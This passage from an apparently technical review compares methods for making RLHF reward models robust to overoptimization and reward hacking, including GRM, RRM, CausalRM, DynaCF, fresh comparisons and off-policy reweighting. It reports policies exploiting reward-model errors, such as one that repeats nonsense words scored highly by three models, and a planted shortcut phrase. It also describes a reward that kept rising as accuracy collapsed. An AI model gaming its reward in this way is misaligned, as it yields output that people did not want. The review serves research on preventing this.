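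The experiments test how well the method predicts existing ratings. Among the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges, it explained 54% to 98% of the variance in ratings, slightly more than the best alternative on each of three datasets. The paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, allow a more direct check because a program can often verify the final answer. The score estimates the chance that the policy will finish correctly from that step, so it depends on the policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error into two parts:

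score − success rate of new policy = (score − success rate of old policy) + (success rate of old policy − success rate of new policy)

The old policy generated the training data. If it succeeds from a certain step 80% of the time and a weaker policy succeeds 50% of the time, even a perfect model of the old policy will overestimate the weaker policy's success rate by 30 percentage points. In the paper's tests with a weaker policy, scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems.

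*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter process reward model's predictions were off by an average of 48 percentage points on a 1-billion-parameter policy's solutions to competition mathematics problems. One correction method reduced the average error to 14 points, while another, based on quantile regression, reduced it only to 38. These figures reflect a change of policy without optimization against the reward model. Such optimization would also favor solutions that the model scores too highly.

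### Asking for a better judgment

Developers can also consult another model instead of lowering an uncertain score. Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs of responses to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before judging. They choose the pairs by epistemic uncertainty because a better judge can do little to resolve real differences in taste. They trained their 8-billion-parameter preference model on only 6,766 human comparisons. Its uncertainty estimate again depends on how far a pair's features lie from the training data.

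The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that deliberately varies the style of good and bad answers.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimate clearly helps find mistakes on these fixed answers, but its benefit to trained policies is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8% when the pairs were selected by uncertainty and 28.5% when they were selected at random. However, a policy trained with 6% of pairs sent at random won 26.5%, less than with no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

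Uncertainty estimates can also help decide what to label next. Gleave and Irving found no advantage in using them this way for summaries, but *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) had more success with steps in mathematical solutions, and found that ensemble disagreement and predictions close to 50% provided complementary information. Uncertainty probably worked better there because a step is usually either right or wrong, so a prediction near 50% often means that the model hasn't learned to judge the step, not that people's tastes differ.

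### Confident errors

Penalizing uncertainty protects a policy only if large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds this error, but shortcut features can violate that assumption.

Whether a wrongly scored answer gets a wide uncertainty estimate depends on the reward model's features and data. Suppose that one feature measures substance, another measures length, and 100 training answers all have the vector (1, 1). With λ = 1, the last-layer width for another such answer is 0.1b. A long but empty answer, at (0, 1), has a width of 0.71b, so the method marks it as unfamiliar. But if the network has merged substance and length into a single feature for "looks thorough", the two answers have the same vector and the same narrow width. The width is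 also narrow if the data contain many long, empty answers that people happened to prefer. In both cases, the score is wrong even though the answer lies close to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that retraining only the last layer on better data can remove a network's reliance on shortcuts, which suggests that the features often separate substance from style. Xu and colleagues report a less reassuring result: on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, their preference model was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, while the judge alone reached 78.9%. If the judge also received 44% of the hard pairs and was right on 78.9% of them, the preference model was right on only about 55% of the hard pairs it kept, the ones it was most confident about.

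## Regularization, altered training data and fresh comparisons

Developers can change what the reward model learns instead of penalizing uncertain scores. They can add a second training objective, alter the training comparisons, or collect new comparisons of the policy's outputs as the policy changes.

### Keeping the ability to write text

A reward model replaces a language model's last layer with a new output layer, which starts with random weights. The gradient for an answer's internal vector is a multiple of those weights, so the first updates push the vectors of winning and losing answers apart in an arbitrary direction. This can damage general features that the network learned in pretraining and needs to judge unfamiliar answers.

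Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old layer alongside the new one. Both layers take the same vector as input. The new one outputs the score, and the old one keeps predicting text. Training minimizes

(1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

where the text loss is low if the old layer gives the chosen answer a high probability. The weight α is usually 0.01. They call the result a generalizable reward model, or GRM.

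The extra text loss should help most when comparisons are scarce. A label is a single bit, whereas a 200-token answer supplies 200 predictions to learn from. Many sets of features fit a small number of labels equally well, and the text loss favors those the model can still use to generate text. As the number of labels grows, the comparisons determine more of the features.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons from that collection and on two other datasets. In the "frozen" rows, training changed only the new output layers.

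| Comparisons | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
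| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary training did worse on HHH-Alignment than leaving the network frozen, as expected if training damages the network's features. The two methods did equally well on MT-Bench.

GRM's advantage over ordinary training on Unified-Feedback shrinks from 2.9 points with 8,000 comparisons to 1.1 with 400,000. On the two outside datasets, the advantage is largest with 40,000 comparisons and about the same with 8,000 as with 400,000. So the text loss helps more with less data, but not consistently. On both outside datasets, GRM with 40,000 comparisons beat ordinary training with 400,000, which shows its practical value more clearly.

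General text from web pages, books and papers worked as well for the text loss as the same amount of text from the chosen answers when there were 400,000 comparisons, but less well when there were 40,000. If the text loss only protected pretrained features, general text should have worked just as well with 40,000 too. Some of the gain probably comes from adapting the network to the kinds of prompts and answers it has to judge.

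Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from a game in which the reward model trains against a policy that exploits it. The derivation applies to the policy implied by the reward model's own scores, but GRM uses a separate output layer in its place, so the derivation doesn't guarantee robustness. They also tried a simpler objective that directly raises the scores of chosen answers. It helped slightly with 400,000 comparisons and not at all with 40,000, so the shared features are a more likely explanation for GRM's success than the game.

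They then optimized policies against reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n with up to 405 samples, the gold reward reached about 1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter GRM and 0.5 with an ordinary reward model. In PPO without a KL penalty, the gold reward soon fell with the ordinary models but kept rising with GRM. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, GRM's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterward. GPT-4o compared the PPO policies on 100 prompts, and those trained with GRM won 68 to 27 with the smaller reward model and 73 to 21 with the larger.

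The alternatives failed differently, as one sample answer shows. A policy trained against the minimum score of three ordinary reward models was asked how to get a kite into the air, and it repeated two nonsense words at great length. All three models must have scored this text highly.

### Margins, label smoothing and other standard regularizers

Yang and colleagues compared GRM with two changes to the loss that take less compute. One is a margin like Llama 2's, which requires a wider score gap when the dataset records a stronger preference. The other is label smoothing, which treats every label as 90% certain, so the loss is lowest at a score gap of 2.2. The table gives average scores on RewardBench and uses the version of GRM with a single-layer reward output.

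| Starting model | Comparisons | Ordinary | Margin | Label smoothing | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

Margins helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one, while label smoothing had no consistent effect. GRM's ten-point gain with Mistral and 40,000 comparisons comes mostly from the reasoning questions, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing also raised that score, to 79.7, so the gain may be due more to one ordinary model scoring low by chance than to GRM.

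Label smoothing did much worse once a policy was optimized against the reward model. With Mistral reward models, the gold reward fell rapidly as the proxy reward rose, in both best-of-n and PPO, and the results were worse than those of the other baselines. Smoothing limits the score gaps on training pairs but not the scores of answers unlike any in the data. It also applies the same correction to common and rare pairs, whereas iterative data smoothing depends on treating them differently.

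The paper's printed formula for label smoothing mistakenly uses the same score difference in both terms, which would only multiply the ordinary loss by 0.8. If the code had the same error, the baseline didn't use label smoothing.

Weight decay and dropout are the most common regularizers for neural networks, but the experiments here provide no evidence about the effect of either. Yang and colleagues kept dropout at 5% in the LoRA weights throughout and did not vary weight decay. The other studies of altered data or fresh comparisons described below report no tests of either, so we don't know whether they would have produced some of GRM's gain without extra computation.

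### Answers to the wrong prompt

Adding a text loss doesn't change which answers are labeled as better. If longer answers win 60% of the comparisons, even a reward model with excellent features can learn to favor length. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) weakens such shortcuts by adding comparisons in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

They shuffle the dataset twice so that each prompt also gets the answers to two unrelated prompts. This gives six answers per prompt and 15 possible pairs, labeled as follows:

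| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers belong to the prompt | 1 | The original human choice |
| Only one belongs | 8 | The one that belongs wins |
| Neither belongs | 6 | Tie |

Suppose that 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones contain bold text. When only one answer in an original pair has bold text, that answer wins 69% of the time. In the eight mixed pairs, chosen and rejected answers appear equally often as winners and as losers, so the bold answer wins 50% of the time. Across all 15 pairs, with ties counted as half a win, the bold answer wins 51% of the time.

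The paper presents a proof that this removes any causal influence of prompt-independent features on the preference, but the conclusion is too strong. A reward model could score answers that belong to the prompt above those that don't, and score bold text higher among the answers that do. It would fit the new pairs perfectly and keep the shortcut for the answers a policy is likely to write. Experiments are needed to show whether networks learn this more complicated rule.

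The method also misses shortcuts that depend on the prompt. Sycophancy is one example, since off-topic answers neither agree nor disagree with an opinion in the prompt. Conversely, the method treats some real qualities as irrelevant. It labels two off-topic answers a tie even if one is clear and the other is barely readable.

Most of the new pairs would be too easy to teach the model much, so Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 comparisons, used it to score a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million training pairs in total. The filter favors pairs the ordinary model got wrong, such as a long off-topic answer beating a short relevant one. In the final dataset, winning answers were slightly shorter on average than losing ones.

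With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that there was less to gain on reasoning because format and length distort judgments of math and code less.

They also used the reward models to select answers and to label data for DPO. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, before and after a statistical adjustment for length. ODIN is an earlier method that corrects only for length, by separating it from quality.

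| Policy | Reward model | Win rate | Adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

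For DPO, the adjusted win rate rose by 19 points but the unadjusted rate by only 2. ODIN achieved 15 of those 19 points by correcting for length alone, and it scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench. Most of the benefit for the DPO policy therefore seems to come from removing the preference for length. The unadjusted best-of-64 win rate rose by more than 5 points, which is better evidence that RRM improved answers in other ways.

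In a cleaner test, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added it at random to some best-of-n candidates, and RRM selected those candidates less often than the ordinary reward model did. But an opening phrase unrelated to the prompt is the easiest kind of shortcut for this method, so the test doesn't show how RRM handles subtler ones.

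*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the off-topic pairs effective. It also reports that training reward models on adversarial examples makes them harder to exploit and improves the policies trained against them.

### Splitting the representation

Two methods from 2026 target a wider range of shortcuts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the network's vector into two parts. The first is meant to hold the real reasons for a preference, and the second everything else, such as length and style. The score depends only on the first part.

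Several losses enforce the split. A decoder has to reconstruct the original vector from both parts, so the network can't discard information. A small adversary learns to predict people's choices from the second part alone, and the network receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, which trains it to make the second part useless for predicting choices. An information bottleneck also penalizes unneeded detail in the first part.

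It is unclear why this should remove shortcuts. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, the adversary can use it, and the reversed gradient pushes length out of the second part. The reconstruction loss then favors keeping it in the first part, where it can affect the score. These losses don't distinguish a feature that causes a preference from one that merely accompanies it.

The method, called CausalRM, nevertheless lost little accuracy when the researchers planted a shortcut in the training data. They added an opening phrase to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, then to 30% of both in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar dialogue fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 points for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier method with a bottleneck but no split, so most of the protection may come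 from the bottleneck.

CausalRM's scores for math solutions also varied much less with length than those of other reward models, which tended to favor shorter solutions. But this test compared different solutions rather than longer and shorter versions of the same one, so differences in content could explain part of the variation.

The math experiments are more informative about policies because the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each reward model. GoalRM, another baseline, adds a contrastive loss that helps the network separate good answers from bad ones.

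| Reward model | Its accuracy, familiar problems | Its accuracy, other problems | Policy's accuracy, familiar problems | Policy's accuracy, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

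CausalRM did best on both measures, but the other rows show that a reward model's accuracy on existing pairs poorly predicts how well its policy will perform. On the less familiar problems, the ordinary model, InfoRM and GoalRM were within a point of one another in accuracy, yet their policies' accuracy ranged from 49.9% to 88.5%. GoalRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model but produced a better policy. InfoRM's reward kept rising during training as its policy's accuracy collapsed. InfoRM's developers might have chosen better settings, but even a badly tuned reward model is concerning if its accuracy looks normal until someone trains a policy with it.

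CausalRM also improved dialogue policies. With the language model Qwen3-Max as judge, the CausalRM policy beat the ordinary model's policy in 54.8% of familiar cases, lost in 12.1% and tied in the rest.

### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited answers to decide how much the reward model should learn from each comparison. Before training, fixed rules produce versions of each chosen answer with different formatting, wording or tone but the same main content. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions against the rejected answer. Each comparison then gets the weight

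max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where sensitivity is the average change in the score gap plus a penalty for edits after which the rejected answer scores higher. If an edit reduces a gap from 2 points to 1.4 without reversing the ranking, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the comparison counts only 40% as much as usual.

This only makes the reward model learn less from comparisons where its current preference depends on style, and doesn't directly teach it to give both versions the same score.

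The researchers trained reward models from Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

Scores improved most on the hard questions, where style favors the wrong answer. But guessing would score 50 on them, so DynaCF only brought the smaller model up to chance.

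DynaCF's weights may help for reasons unrelated to style. The ranking penalty applies whenever the edited answer scores below the rejected one, even if the original answer did too, so DynaCF also gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks wrongly. Dropping hard pairs improved policies in earlier work on DPO. Sensitivity is measured in reward points, so it also tends to grow as score gaps widen, which slows training on pairs the model already ranks confidently. Randomly reassigning the same weights among the comparisons would control for the reduced training, but not for the bias against hard pairs.

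Calculating the weights once before training gave the 4-billion-parameter model an overall RM-Bench score of 66.4, lower than with ordinary training, because the model had not yet learned which features to rely on. Recalculating them more often produced steadily better scores. Liu, Miao and colleagues did not train a policy against the resulting reward model, and given InfoRM's collapse, a gain on fixed pairs is not enough to assume that a policy would improve.

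### New comparisons from the current policy

Changing the loss or the old comparisons can't teach a reward model how people feel about answers nobody has judged. Bai and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons as their policies improved. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and policy. They updated the policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

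More data would be expected to help regardless of its source, so a control experiment used datasets of equal size. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The other was trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the initial model, best-of-n selection and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy that used the reward model trained on the mixture.

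This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters, though the prompts also differed, because the policies trained on prompts from their own comparison datasets. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their crowdworkers' judgments improved over the project, which would have made the later labels more reliable.

The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on answers from the initial model, 70% on best-of-n answers and 67% on answers from RLHF policies. Accuracy could fall this way without the model becoming worse at judging, because better policies write answers that are closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model is right only 74% of the time if the true gap between two answers is 1.05 points, and 67% if it is 0.71. When answers are closer in quality, each new label also provides less information about which one is better.

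### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues also used their four-round simulation to test ways to reuse what earlier rounds produced. In each round, they added about 1,000 comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model for five epochs, and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly all the results are averages over eight random seeds.

Fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of training data stayed the same. A fourth-round reward model trained on only the newest comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, but its policy kept a positive gold reward at KL divergences where the first-round policy's had fallen below zero. A reward model trained on a sample of the same size from all four rounds did slightly better. Pooling all the comparisons had an advantage as early as the second round. But by the fourth round the pool held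 only about 4,000 comparisons, in the range where Gao and colleagues had found unusually large gains from adding data. Pooling could help less for a developer who starts with 100,000.

The researchers also tried reusing the earlier reward models instead of their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of all the models so far was no better than using the latest one, and averaging their weights made little difference. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked substantially better, and by the fourth round both came close to pooling the data.

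Starting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy never recovered from overoptimization in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become too uniform for further training to find better ones. Starting from an interpolation between the weights of the previous round's initial and final policies produced steady improvement, but it did not match returning to the original fine-tuned policy and could not recover the worst runs.

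The gains became small after the third round. To see why some overoptimization remained, the researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, since their averages can match even when their highest scores differ. In every round, the two distributions became more alike as the policy's answers approached those in the newest comparisons, then diverged as the answers moved past them. Each new round of labels covers the last policy's answers, but the next policy produces different ones.

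### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to get some of the same benefit from old ones. It retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each the weight

[π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

where π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current and original policies give to each answer. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts six times as much.

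Reweighting helps when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. The model has to be wrong somewhere, and reweighting moves its errors away from the answers that the current policy writes. In a two-dimensional example with a tiny reward network, ordinary PPO stalled, while three rounds of reweighting led to a nearly optimal policy.

Language is harder because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, so the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. The language experiments therefore use weights raised to the power 0.001, along with a second adjustment that limits the largest ones. With that exponent, a comparison whose original weight is a million times another's counts only about 1.4% more, so the reward model trains on almost the same data as before.

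Yet the policies improved considerably on summaries. With a gold model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% after three stages, averaged over three seeds. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy rose from 64.9% with GRPO to 79.8%. The gains on a chatbot task were only 3 to 4 points.

An ablation with a single seed suggests where the improvement came from:

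| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimizer and value function | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring KL from the previous stage's policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The full method also measures its KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. That change alone produced 7.9 of the 9 points gained with two stages. Retraining the reward model could explain some of the remaining gain even if the weights don't help, because a new model makes different chance errors and the policy can no longer exploit the old model's errors. The ablations don't test this because they kept the original reward model, but retraining it with equal weights would.

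### Which errors each approach can correct

Suppose a reward model scores long answers too highly. If it learned this from a few careless labels, GRM's text loss is a promising remedy, since it worked well with small datasets and reversed labels. More comparisons of any kind should help too. But if most of the labels favor length, better features won't stop the reward model from learning the preference.

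Altering the data can weaken that preference if developers can specify what shouldn't matter. RRM assumes that anything unrelated to the prompt is irrelevant, and DynaCF relies on its editing rules to determine what is. CausalRM doesn't require developers to specify irrelevant features, so its training objective provides no clear way to distinguish shortcuts from valid reasons for preferring a response.

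The error may also appear only when the policy starts writing answers much longer than any in the data. Fresh comparisons address this because people can read the new answers and reject them. Such comparisons can also correct a shortcut once the policy follows it further than people like. Reweighting the old comparisons has the same aim, but it can only shift emphasis among answers that people have already judged, so it can't show what people think of a two-page answer if nobody has judged one.

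None of these methods helps much when people's immediate preferences are themselves the problem, as they seem to have been with the withdrawn GPT-4o update.
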